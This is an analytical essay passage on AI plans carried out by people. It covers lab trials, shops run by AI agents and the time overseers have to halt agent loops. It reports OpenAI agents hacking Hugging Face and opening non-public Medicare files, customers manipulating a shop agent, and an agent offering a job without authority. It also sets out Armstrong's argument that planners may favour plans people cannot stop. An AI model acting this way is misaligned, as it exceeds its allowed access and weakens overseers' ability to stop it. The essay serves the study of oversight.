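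## Trials and case reports in which people carried out a model's plans

Several companies and research groups have had people carry out models' plans in laboratories, small businesses and shops, where results can take days to arrive. They didn't compare fast and slow loops either, but their results give some idea of how much people's reports helped the planner and how much the outcome depended on the skill of the people doing the work.

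### A 79-fold gain, mostly from a single round

The real case closest to the baker's loop took place at Red Queen Bio, a biosecurity start-up. OpenAI's *Measuring AI’s capability to accelerate biological research in the wet lab* (2025) describes how GPT-5 tried to improve molecular cloning, a routine method that joins pieces of DNA and puts them into bacteria, which copy them. In each round, GPT-5 proposed eight to ten ways of joining the DNA, and scientists tried them and uploaded the results. A cycle of experiments took a day or two. After five rounds and 44 reactions, the best reaction was 2.6 times as efficient as the standard one.

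For the other half of the method, getting the DNA into the bacteria, GPT-5 proposed 13 procedures in one round, with no reports to learn from. The scientists tried them, and OpenAI kept the best, which was 36 times as efficient as the standard procedure. Together, the two improvements raised efficiency 79-fold, less than the 94-fold that multiplying their separate gains would give.

Most of the gain therefore came from one-shot advice. A 36-fold improvement is just over five doublings, and a 2.6-fold improvement is about 1.4. This doesn't show that feedback is useless, because the two halves were different problems and the second may have had more room for improvement.

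Even in the half with five rounds, it is unclear how much the reports contributed. GPT-5 proposed the first round's best reaction before seeing any results, and in a later comparison that reaction was 2.39 times as efficient as the standard one. If this figure is comparable to the one for the fifth-round reaction, four rounds of reports added only about 9%. However, the two figures come from separate experiments, and the fifth-round reaction was the strongest that OpenAI retested. To measure what the reports added, OpenAI would have needed a second run in which GPT-5 proposed all 44 reactions at once.

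People chose the goal, and OpenAI deliberately picked a harmless system. Once the rounds began, the scientists filtered the plans much less than the baker does. They postponed reactions that needed ingredients that weren't in stock, but the standard prompts didn't let them steer GPT-5 with their own ideas.

OpenAI filtered the reports much more heavily, giving GPT-5 only the best-performing results, each from a single measurement. Some of these results probably looked good by chance. When OpenAI retested the top eight reactions, many had smaller effects than before. One family of reactions gave such variable results that a single lucky one could keep the whole family in later rounds, where GPT-5 would continue to build on it.

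OpenAI also thinks that its fixed prompts kept GPT-5 looking for new ideas when it could have refined the ones it had. Tse warned against this kind of excessive probing in the 1970s.

Miles Wang, who worked on the project at OpenAI, told Axios that the result was a novel improvement but "not a foundational breakthrough in molecular biology". The project had no comparison group of scientists who planned 44 reactions of their own, so the results don't show whether GPT-5 planned better than scientists would have.

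### Six rounds in six months

Two months later, OpenAI described a second loop, which used a robotic laboratory in Boston belonging to the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. GPT-5 designed chemical mixtures for making a protein without living cells, robots prepared the mixtures and measured how much protein each produced, and software returned the results. According to OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026), the system tested more than 36,000 mixtures, and the cost of the protein fell to 40% below the best published figure.

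Each round took weeks, even with robots. In *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues report six rounds in six months. The last three took two months, or about three weeks each, which leaves about 40 days each for the first three. The chemical reaction itself usually ran for 20 hours.

| | Red Queen Bio | Ginkgo |
|---|---|---|
| Who ran the experiments | Scientists | Robots, with people preparing and loading materials |
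| Rounds | 5 | 6 |
| Different reactions per round | 8 to 10 | 1,656 to 7,809 |
| Time | 1 to 2 days per cycle of experiments | About 3 to 6 weeks per round |

OpenAI doesn't give the total time for the first project, so its rounds may have taken longer than the experiments did. Even so, Ginkgo's advantage was clearly the number of trials per round. Smith and colleagues count 29,527 different mixtures across the six rounds, with the rest of the 36,000 on other plates. At nine reactions a round and a day or two per round, the scientists at Red Queen Bio would have needed 9 to 18 years to try that many. The theory of batched learning also recommends a few very large rounds when the options don't change between rounds.

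Smith and colleagues don't say how the time divided up, but they describe a good deal of human work between rounds, which faster robots would not have shortened. In the first round, identical mixtures gave results that varied by more than 40%, which GPT-5 criticised in its laboratory notes. Staff then diluted some ingredients and replaced others so that the machines could dispense them accurately, and the typical variation fell to 17%. Staff also bought ingredients that GPT-5 had asked for, but most of the enzymes it suggested weren't on sale, so they were never tested. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks build an autonomous lab* concludes from the manual corrections that the process was not purely autonomous.

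The biggest improvement came in the fourth round, just after the team had changed several things at once. GPT-5 gained access to the internet, a computer and the paper describing the record it was trying to beat. The reports it received became far more detailed and included raw measurements, dispensing errors and the actual length of each reaction. Ginkgo also supplied better DNA and a better cell extract. Because these changes came together, nobody can say how much of the improvement was due to the more detailed reports.

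Michael Jewett, whose laboratory held the previous record, called the new recipe "broadly similar" to his own and said it was difficult to know how much his published work had helped (Buntz, 2026, *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark*). But GPT-5 was not merely copying him, because it had proposed one of his most important substitutions before it had access to his paper.

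Here too, people chose the goal. Reshma Shetty, Ginkgo's co-founder, told Buntz that the two companies considered several problems before picking this one, and that people set limits on the experiments GPT-5 could design. A program rejected designs the robots couldn't carry out. GPT-5 produced twice as many designs as each round needed so enough would pass.

For the first three rounds, the team also had a second language model act as a senior scientist and score the designs. They could not establish that this helped. The best mixtures came from high-scoring and low-scoring designs alike, and costs kept falling in the two rounds that used no scores.

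The result covers a single protein. When Smith and colleagues tried one of the new mixtures on twelve other proteins, six reached a level that a standard test could detect. The team also took the old record's cost from the published paper instead of running the old recipe alongside the new ones, so some of the 40% could reflect differences between the two laboratories.

### Human hands and robot hands

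Red Queen Bio also tested whether a robot could replace its scientists. A language model translated a written protocol into movements, a camera system located the equipment, and the robot ran both the standard method and the best reaction from the first round. In the robot's runs, the new reaction was 2.13 times as efficient as the standard one, compared with 2.39 times when done by hand. But the robot obtained about a tenth as many bacterial colonies as the scientists did.

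If the report contains only the ratio, the planner will reach nearly the same conclusion from either executor's results. But the random error in a count of N is about √N, which is 5% for 400 colonies and 16% for 40. A clumsier executor, which gets fewer colonies, therefore has to repeat an experiment more often to report an equally reliable result. The robot tested only two protocols, so the comparison doesn't show whether the same reaction would have done best if the robot had run all 44.

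At Ginkgo, GPT-5 learned mainly from robots' measurements of mixtures in the tiny wells of plastic plates, but the headline 40% saving comes from tubes, in which staff retested leading mixtures by hand. Tubes usually gave higher yields, probably because more oxygen reached the mixture. The recipe with the lowest cost in tubes produced 3.04 grams of protein per litre there and 0.29 in the wells. Another recipe produced 2.77 grams per litre in tubes and 0.78 in the wells. A planner given only the yields in the wells would have ranked the second recipe higher.

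Robots also carry out instructions that a technician working by hand might well question. Two of the 480 plates that GPT-5 designed for the six rounds had basic flaws, and the robots ran both. For one of them, GPT-5's code converted units wrongly, so its wells contained only two sugars.

Less than 1% of the plates failed in this way, and the failures wasted only materials, so the software checks were good enough for this job. The other flaw was that GPT-5 exceeded the permitted volume. Staff then added a check to prevent this, but such a check catches only mistakes that someone has anticipated.

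### When novices do the work

Professionals carried out GPT-5's plans in these projects. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, studied 153 people with little or no laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone.

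Over eight weeks and 39 four-hour sessions, each participant worked alone on five tasks that together model how to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. The easiest of these was keeping a cell culture alive and growing.

| | With models | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed all three core tasks | 4 of 77 (5.2%) | 5 of 76 (6.6%) |
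| Completed the cell culture task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Completed it, among those who attended at least 35 sessions | 79.7% | 62.5% |

So few people finished the core tasks that the first row is weak evidence either way. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of 18.8% without models and 40.4% with them. At the rate they saw, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. When they pooled all the tasks, they estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with models also got further before they stopped. For 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked, the share of people who completed the step was larger with models than without them.

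Having too few exchanges with the models doesn't seem to have held the participants back. Those with models sent an average of 23 messages a day, or about one every ten minutes. The average participant attended 37 sessions, which makes about 850 messages in total, although many would not have completed a round because the person had done nothing since the previous message. People who used the models more heavily were not significantly more likely to succeed at the cell culture task.

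The novices had more trouble judging the models' advice. The models often gave wrong genetic sequences or named the wrong ingredients, and Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not know enough to recognise such mistakes or ask the right follow-up question. People with models ordered their first materials sooner than those without, but the two groups ordered the correct materials about equally often.

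The participants' reports may also have been poor. Forty per cent of the people with access to models never uploaded a picture, so the models had to rely on a novice's description of cells or equipment the novice had never seen. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model, probably because some laboratory skills are easier to copy from a video than to learn from text. Between the second and eighth weeks, people with access to models became less convinced that the models were helping, while people without access became more convinced that models would have helped.

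Good advice can't make up for unskilled hands. Suppose the baker has never made croissants, and the recipe has ten steps. If she gets each step right 80% of the time even when she knows exactly what to do, she will get through the whole recipe in

0.8¹⁰ ≈ 11%

of her attempts. Perfect instructions won't raise that figure, but practice will. At 90% per step, she would succeed in 35% of attempts. A planner can help her decide what to practise, but its reports will consist mostly of failures, and it will have to work out each time whether the recipe or the baker was at fault.

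For roughly the last two weeks of the trial, the novices had access to GPT-5, a planner much like the one used at Red Queen Bio. The comparison suggests that the skill of the person carrying out the plan matters a great deal, but the two projects set different tasks, and Red Queen Bio had no novices for comparison.

The researchers chose the goals in this trial but gave no instructions on how to reach them. The participants decided which task to attempt, which advice to follow and what to tell the models. Hong and colleagues warn that their result does not estimate the worst that a leading model could enable, because both models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The trial also had no group that could ask for a plan but not report back, so it doesn't separate the value of the first plan from that of later corrections.

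### Good and bad choices from the same advice

Unlike the participants in the biology trial, who were all beginners, entrepreneurs vary widely in how well they run their businesses. *The Uneven Impact of Generative AI on Entrepreneurial Performance*, by Otis, Clarke and colleagues, describes a five-month field experiment with 640 entrepreneurs in Kenya. The researchers gave a randomly chosen group access to a business adviser built on GPT-4, a model from 2023. These entrepreneurs asked their own questions and decided which answers to act on.

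The researchers found no clear effect on average revenues or profits. But according to the published version of the study, *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, the adviser lowered the performance of businesses that were weak at the start by nearly 10% and may have raised that of strong ones by more than 15%. The two groups of entrepreneurs did not differ noticeably in the questions they asked or the advice they received. The gap seems to have come from which advice they chose to implement.

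An article by the HBS AI Institute at Harvard illustrates this with a case very like the baker's, in which someone gets five ideas from an AI and picks the wrong one. Suppose three of the planner's five suggestions would each add $100 to the baker's weekly sales, and the other two would each subtract $150. If she picked three at random, she would gain nothing on average. Picking the three good ones would gain her $300, while picking both bad ones and one good one would lose her $200. The suggestions would be the same in every case, so the result would depend only on which ones she picked.

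This weakens the argument that a person in the loop improves its results, because the entrepreneurs who most needed to refuse bad advice seem to have been the worst at doing so. A current model might offer fewer bad suggestions than GPT-4 did, which would make poor choices less harmful. That wouldn't necessarily close the gap between stronger and weaker entrepreneurs, since the stronger ones could also get more out of better advice.

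Reporting results to the adviser regularly might help weaker entrepreneurs more than a better model would, because the adviser could withdraw suggestions that had failed. The Kenyan trial can't test this, because the researchers randomised access to the adviser, not how often people reported results.

### Shops with an AI manager and human staff

Stocking shelves takes much less skill than cloning DNA. In the best-known experiments on AI-run shops, people could easily carry out the planner's instructions, and most of the mistakes came from the planner.

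Anthropic and Andon Labs, a company that tests AI systems in real settings, began Project Vend in 2025. A Claude model they nicknamed Claudius ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. It could change prices itself, but it had to message people to have the shelves restocked. The companies instructed the model to generate profits by stocking popular products, according to the part of the instructions that Willison reproduces in *Project Vend*.

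The first version of the shop lost money. Customers could message Claudius whenever they liked, so it got plenty of reports, but Anthropic found that it did not reliably learn from them. An employee asked why it gave Anthropic staff a 25% discount when they made up 99% of its customers. Claudius called this an excellent point and announced that it would drop discount codes, but was offering them again within days. Its full history was too long for the model to read at once, so it relied on notes. Another customer offered 100 dollars for a six-pack of a soft drink that costs 15 dollars online, and Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

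The customers also had something to gain from what they told the model, whereas the person reporting to the baker's planner wants the shop to do well. Many customers talked the model into giving discounts, and some got items for free. *Wall Street Journal* reporters who later tested such a machine manipulated it into giving away its entire stock, according to Slashdot's *A Visit to San Francisco's AI-run Store* (2026).

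Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes a second version of the shop, with newer models, better tools and a rule that Claudius had to check costs and delivery times before quoting a price. This version did much better than the first, and losing weeks became rare. Claudius still had no means of payment, so a person had to approve each purchase.

People also caught plans that the software would have let through. Claudius was ready to sign a contract fixing the price of onions months ahead until an employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans such contracts. It also offered another employee a security guard job at $10 an hour, well below California's minimum wage. The offer stood until a colleague told Claudius it had no authority to hire anyone.

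A second AI did far worse as a filter. Anthropic gave Claudius a manager, another Claude model, whose approval it needed for financial decisions. The manager approved Claudius's requests to treat customers leniently about eight times as often as it refused them. Anthropic attributes this partly to their sharing an underlying model and therefore many of the same blind spots. The reviewer at Ginkgo was also a language model, and its scores brought no clear benefit either.

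In 2026 Andon Labs moved on to a real shop. According to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026), the company signed a three-year lease in San Francisco and gave 100,000 dollars and a credit card to Luna, an agent that also uses a Claude model. KTVU's *New store managed by AI agents opens in San Francisco* reports that the owners told Luna to make a profit. Luna handles hiring, stock and prices, while human attendants greet customers and fill the shelves, according to Axios' *We visited San Francisco's AI-run store so you don't have to* (2026).

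Luna gives the staff tasks through Slack, a workplace messaging service, and can ask them for photographs of the shop, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, a Ukrainian-language summary of a Bloomberg report. Luna ordered too many kinds of scented candle and at first scheduled too few people for the busy weekend hours, but changed the schedule after a discussion with the team. By late April the shop had lost about 13,000 dollars. A visitor in September found no customers, according to Slashdot.

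A café that Andon Labs opened in Stockholm seems to have started better. PYMNTS's *Andon Labs Handed an AI a Café and Business Boomed* (2026) reports strong business two weeks after the company handed it to an agent called Mona. But two weeks is a short time, and an AI-run café attracts curious visitors. Neither business has a similar human-run shop to compare it with, so nobody can tell how much of its success or failure is due to the AI. Andon Labs has said that it mainly wants to learn where the agents fail and isn't trying to build a chain.

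The baker can drop her planner on any Monday, but in these shops Luna can dismiss the people who carry out its plans. Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that in August Luna dismissed a worker who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts. Luna did so only after being reminded of the relevant policy, which it had written itself.

An employee who could lose their job is less free to refuse a step in a model's plan than a shop owner is. Andon Labs reduces this pressure by employing the staff itself and guaranteeing their pay, according to Fortune (2026), and its human team handles personnel matters. If a business gave its AI manager full control over pay and dismissal, employees would still carry out its plans but would be much less likely to refuse a step.

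## Whether a slow loop leaves people time to stop it

When the person carrying out a plan can't safely refuse a step, someone else may still be able to stop the plan before the next step. They have more time to do this when the loop waits for people than when it runs in software. How much the extra time helps depends on how soon anyone notices a problem, and on whether the harm builds up over many rounds or happens in one.

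### A switch and a reason to use it

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation*, Norbert Wiener (1960) warned that people may be too slow to control the machines they build, just as a driver who reacts too late hits the wall even if the brakes work. He expected people to understand a learning machine's strategy eventually, but perhaps long after the machine had finished its task, when criticism would be useless. Programs that learned to play draughts were already an example. After 10 to 20 hours of play and training, they could beat the people who had programmed them.

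He argued that stopping a machine takes information as well as the power to act. He compared an operator without information to a patient with locomotor ataxia, whose muscles work but who falls over because he can't feel the position of his legs. In another example, a bottle factory owner who programs the factory for maximum output may go bankrupt from unsold bottles before he learns that he should have stopped production six months earlier.

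The baker can stop her loop more easily than the factory owner can, because the planner's suggestions have no effect until she acts on them. A software agent, by contrast, carries on until someone intervenes. Anything the baker has already set up on the planner's advice, such as a weekly standing order for flour, also continues until she cancels it.

### Rounds completed before a halt

Suppose people need a time L to notice a problem and respond, and each round lasts a time τ. The loop then completes about

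N = L / τ

rounds before it halts. Two incidents in 2026 give an idea of how large L can be. Both involved fast software agents, so they are evidence about how quickly organisations respond, not about how slow loops behave.

OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, from July 11 to July 13. Hugging Face ended the attack two days after detecting it, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI took ten days to tell Hugging Face*. Reuters' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* reports that OpenAI had traced the attack to its agents by about July 20, when the two companies first discussed it. OpenAI told Reuters that the article contained several inaccuracies but didn't specify them. By this account, OpenAI took up to about nine days to find out, and the attack might have lasted that long if Hugging Face had not stopped it.

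The other incident went unnoticed for longer. On June 18 an OpenAI agent opened non-public files on a website with statistics about Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The government said the agent had not accessed any personal information. OpenAI notified the government on September 10. The prime minister, Anthony Albanese, called the delay "way too long", according to AP's *OpenAI’s breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese*. Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* puts the delay at 84 days, long enough for the baker to complete all twelve of her weekly rounds.

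| Length of a round | Rounds in 2 days | Rounds in 9 days | Rounds in 84 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| One minute | 2,880 | 12,960 | 120,960 |
| One hour | 48 | 216 | 2,016 |
| One day | 2 | 9 | 84 |
| One week | 0 | 1 | 12 |

Software can act more often than once a minute. Antena 3's *Modelele AI „evadate” ale OpenAI au petrecut 4 zile pe internet*, a Romanian summary of a Politico story, cites Hugging Face's count of 17,600 actions between July 9 and July 13, or about three a minute. At one action a day, the same number would take about 48 years.

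Most of the delay in the Medicare case came before anyone could respond. According to Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach*, OpenAI's security team had recorded the incident by August 12, about eight weeks after it happened. The company took another four weeks to email the agency that runs the website. The agency's staff found the email a day and a half later and took the site offline on September 15, 89 days after the incident. A faster way to shut the site down could have saved at most five of those days.

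L also depends on when the count starts. CyberScoop's *OpenAI* reports that OpenAI found the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack had emerged more than two months earlier. Counting from then extends the nine days to at least ten weeks, long enough for a weekly loop to run ten times.

In September OpenAI published a framework for reporting such incidents. According to an email quoted by Information Age, the deadlines are six business days for incidents that are ready for disclosure and twelve for those that need a minor investigation. Incidents affecting a third party, where someone outside the company may need to act, go on a slower track. Tom's Hardware reports that OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice of these "as soon as possible".

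### When a longer round doesn't help

The formula treats L as fixed, but people often notice a problem only from its results, which arrive once a round. Suppose they need k rounds of results to see it and a further time a to respond. Then L = a + kτ, and

N = a/τ + k.

If k is 3 and a is two days, a loop with one round a minute completes 2,883 rounds before it halts, a daily loop completes 5, and a weekly loop completes about 3. Slowing the loop from one round a minute to one a day prevents nearly all of the rounds. Slowing it further, to one a week, prevents only two more and delays the halt from day 5 to day 23.

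A longer delay between rounds can make the harm worse. Suppose the planner saves flour by making an 800-gram loaf 5 grams lighter every round, and customers complain once it is 60 grams lighter, which takes twelve rounds at any pace. The baker then sells light loaves for about twelve days if the rounds are daily, but for about twelve weeks if they are weekly.

The same floor applies if she doesn't check every plan. If she picks one plan in four at random to read carefully, she takes four rounds on average to reach one, whether a round lasts a day or a month.

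At the other extreme, the harm is complete within one round. If the planner suggests a five-year lease on a second shop and the baker signs it on Monday afternoon, she can't use the six days before her next report to stop it. If she always waited until the following Monday to sign anything she couldn't undo, she would have a week to reconsider, and the loop would still complete one round a week. To stop an irreversible step, she needs time between the plan and the action, but most of the delay in her loop comes after the action, while she waits for customers.

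Wiener didn't think that a slower process was always safer. He wrote that trouble arises whenever two controllers work on very different time scales, whichever of them is slower. His example was science, where 50 years are like a day in a person's life, so each scientist can contemplate only a small part of the process. A five-year business plan with one step a week has about 260 steps. The manager who carries out the last step may never have met the person who carried out the first, and each may find their own step reasonable.

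### A thousand bakeries

Suppose that a thousand bakeries each complete one round a day, and one planner works from all their records. Each bakery's loop is slow, but the planner receives a thousand reports a day, as many as one bakery would supply in nearly three years. With M loops, the number of rounds before a halt is M × L/τ. In nine days these bakeries complete 9,000 rounds, about 70% of the 12,960 that a single loop would complete at one round a minute. If the bakeries reported weekly, 10,080 of them would be needed to match that loop.

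The 9,000 rounds still form sequences of only nine steps. The planner can use them to learn which of many loaves sells best, or which wording persuades bakers to accept a suggestion, because these questions can be split into separate tests that run at the same time. A thirty-step plan still takes thirty days if each step depends on the result of the one before.

A shared planner is harder to stop. If one baker in a thousand stops following its advice, the other loops keep running, and only the company that runs the planner can stop them all. She may also see no reason to stop, because if her daily sales normally vary by 10%, she won't notice a suggestion that lowers them by 1%. The average over a thousand independent shops varies by only about 0.3%, so the company could detect the loss in a day. Shared memory can therefore help people notice harm sooner, as well as speed up learning, provided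 that someone searches the records for it.

Some harms arise only when many loops run together. Gwern Branwen's *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* discusses the navigation apps Google Maps and Waze, which only suggest routes, but so many drivers follow them that the suggestions change the traffic. When each driver takes their own fastest route, everyone's journey can become slower. Similarly, if the planner told a thousand bakers in one region to buy from the same cheap mill, the mill might run out of flour by Wednesday, even though the advice to each baker was sensible.

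### Plans that nobody wants to stop

A pause between rounds is useful only if people want to use it. In *Tools versus agents*, Armstrong argued that the chance of being stopped affects which plans a planner proposes. He imagined a plan to kill people one after another. An agent could start carrying it out at once, but a tool would need people to do the killing, and they would become suspicious after the first two deaths and stop. Since the plan would fail, a tool that searches for successful plans wouldn't propose it.

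So far this is reassuring, but the same reasoning favours plans that people can't stop once they have started them, or won't want to stop until it is too late. Suppose the baker's planner compares three plans by how much each would add to her weekly sales, allowing for the chance that she abandons it.

| Plan | Gain if she completes it | Chance that she completes it | Expected gain |
|---|---|---|---|
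| Replace the butter with cheap fat, a little more each week for 12 weeks | $1,000 | 0.5¹² ≈ 0.02% | $0.24 |
| Introduce a new range of loaves over 12 weeks | $600 | 0.99¹² ≈ 89% | $532 |
| Sign a five-year lease on a second shop in week one | $800 | 90% | $720 |

The butter plan fails because she has twelve chances to notice the taste. The lease scores highest because it needs her consent only once, even though the new loaves would be far easier to abandon if they went wrong. Adding more pauses to the loop would lower the scores of the two gradual plans without changing the lease's score.

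Armstrong made a similar argument about plans that bring people back for advice. A superintelligent adviser is one of the resources people have, and almost any plan works better if the adviser can correct it along the way. Replanning after each report helped in this way in the olive-loaf example. A planner that compared "follow this list" with "follow this list and report every Sunday" would therefore score the second higher, even if being consulted was not one of its goals. Armstrong thought that the highest-scoring plans might also include building another AI with the same aim, or removing the restrictions on this one.

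He assumed a superintelligent planner with no goals except the ones people give it. The argument also requires the planner to predict how people will react to a plan and to count those reactions in the plan's score. He concluded that a tool seemed only slightly safer than a free agent.

### Scoring a plan as shown or as carried out

In the discussion beneath *Tools versus agents*, one commenter pointed out that taking people's reactions into account might make plans more reasonable. For example, a plan to kill everyone would score badly because nobody would agree to it. The commenter accepted that considering those reactions might also push the planner towards misleading plans that people find attractive.

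Another commenter objected that a tool isn't trying to make anything happen. It only reports which plans score highest on P, the quantity the user wants to maximise. The reply was that this depends on what P measures. The two possibilities are

E[P | the plan is carried out] and E[P | the plan is shown].

The first score puts the butter plan at the top of the baker's list, at 1,000 dollars, and she reads it and refuses. The second score accounts for her likely refusal, so the butter plan is no longer on the list and the lease is at the top. The first score keeps dangerous plans visible, but it may also fill the list with plans she would never accept. The commenter who drew the distinction also thought that a score that ignored people's reactions might be harder to define, because a plan's expected consequences are the natural measure of its quality.

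Other commenters said that Armstrong had assumed an opaque AI, whereas Karnofsky had in mind a less powerful one whose reasoning people could follow. One gave the example of a spam filter that works by a simple statistical rule. People can't interpret every number in it, but they know how it works and what to adjust. Someone replied that nearly every other method in use was more opaque than that. Today's language models are far more opaque. Someone also suggested that people could monitor a weaker AI, which would in turn monitor a stronger one. Anthropic later tried something like this in its office shop, where the AI manager turned out to be a weak check.

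Part of the argument in Armstrong's thought experiment doesn't depend on a superintelligence. If a developer keeps the versions of a planner whose plans users complete most often, this selection will favour both plans that people don't want to stop and plans that they have no chance to stop. Completion rates alone don't distinguish the two. The baker could tell them apart by asking, for each plan, how many weeks she has to back out and what she would lose by doing so.

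### The pressure to remove the person

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* is mainly about whether competition will let people stay in the loop at all. Gwern relies on Amdahl's law, under which speeding up one part of a process helps less as the other parts take up more of the total time. If a person takes up half the time a trading program needs for a decision, making the rest instantaneous only doubles its speed. A rival that removes the person can go much faster. Gwern argues that no profitable high-frequency trading firm can keep many people in its loops, which is also why people struggle to intervene before losses mount when something goes wrong.

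The law also limits how much time a loop can save by removing human judgement. If the baker spends an hour every Monday judging the plan, removing that hour from the 168-hour week would make the loop only 0.6% faster, because baking and waiting for customers take up the rest. Robots don't necessarily change this, since the rounds in Ginkgo's robotic laboratory still took weeks.

In her online shop, by contrast, a price change might produce useful sales data within ten minutes, while she takes six hours on average to approve each change. Removing her approval would then make the loop 37 times as fast and raise the number of rounds in a nine-day lag from 35 to 1,296. The temptation to remove her is therefore strongest where doing so would allow the most rounds before anyone noticed a problem.

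Gwern adds that the person may eventually make the results worse. In advanced chess, where people play with the help of programs, grandmasters at first chose most of the moves themselves, but players later mainly picked from the programs' suggestions. Gwern says that by about 2007 human mistakes, including clicks on the wrong square, increasingly decided games, and that people now contribute mostly by preparing openings. He also argues that agents learn better than tools because they can choose which data to collect. The baker's planner already has some of this advantage because it chooses what she tests, but it has to wait for her results.

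Events since then give the argument mixed support. For several years the most capable general-purpose AI systems were chatbots that only replied to users, which fits Karnofsky's expectation better than Gwern's. Developers have since given such models tools and let them act without a person approving each step. At one minute each, approving the 17,600 actions in the Hugging Face incident would have taken one person about seven 40-hour weeks, which suggests why developers don't require approval for every action.

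The AI-run shops kept some human checks. Anthropic had a person approve Claudius's purchases. Andon Labs let Luna recruit staff but formally employed them itself, so that their jobs didn't depend on the AI's judgement alone. Both shops were experiments, so the companies' caution is weak evidence of what an ordinary shop would do if its competitors had dropped such checks.

Gwern concedes that regulation and the fear of rare disasters can slow the change. The Medicare incident, for example, strengthened the Australian government's case for an AI safety law in 2027, according to Information Age. But a law that requires human approval can't guarantee that people will look closely at what they approve. Gwern points to the US Air Force, which struggled to recruit and keep enough people to oversee its drones, and to signs that the pressure of work was leading those people to approve decisions without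 proper review. If the baker had to approve 200 price changes a day in her online shop and spent two seconds on each, she would finish in less than seven minutes, and would probably learn of a bad change only from its effect on sales.
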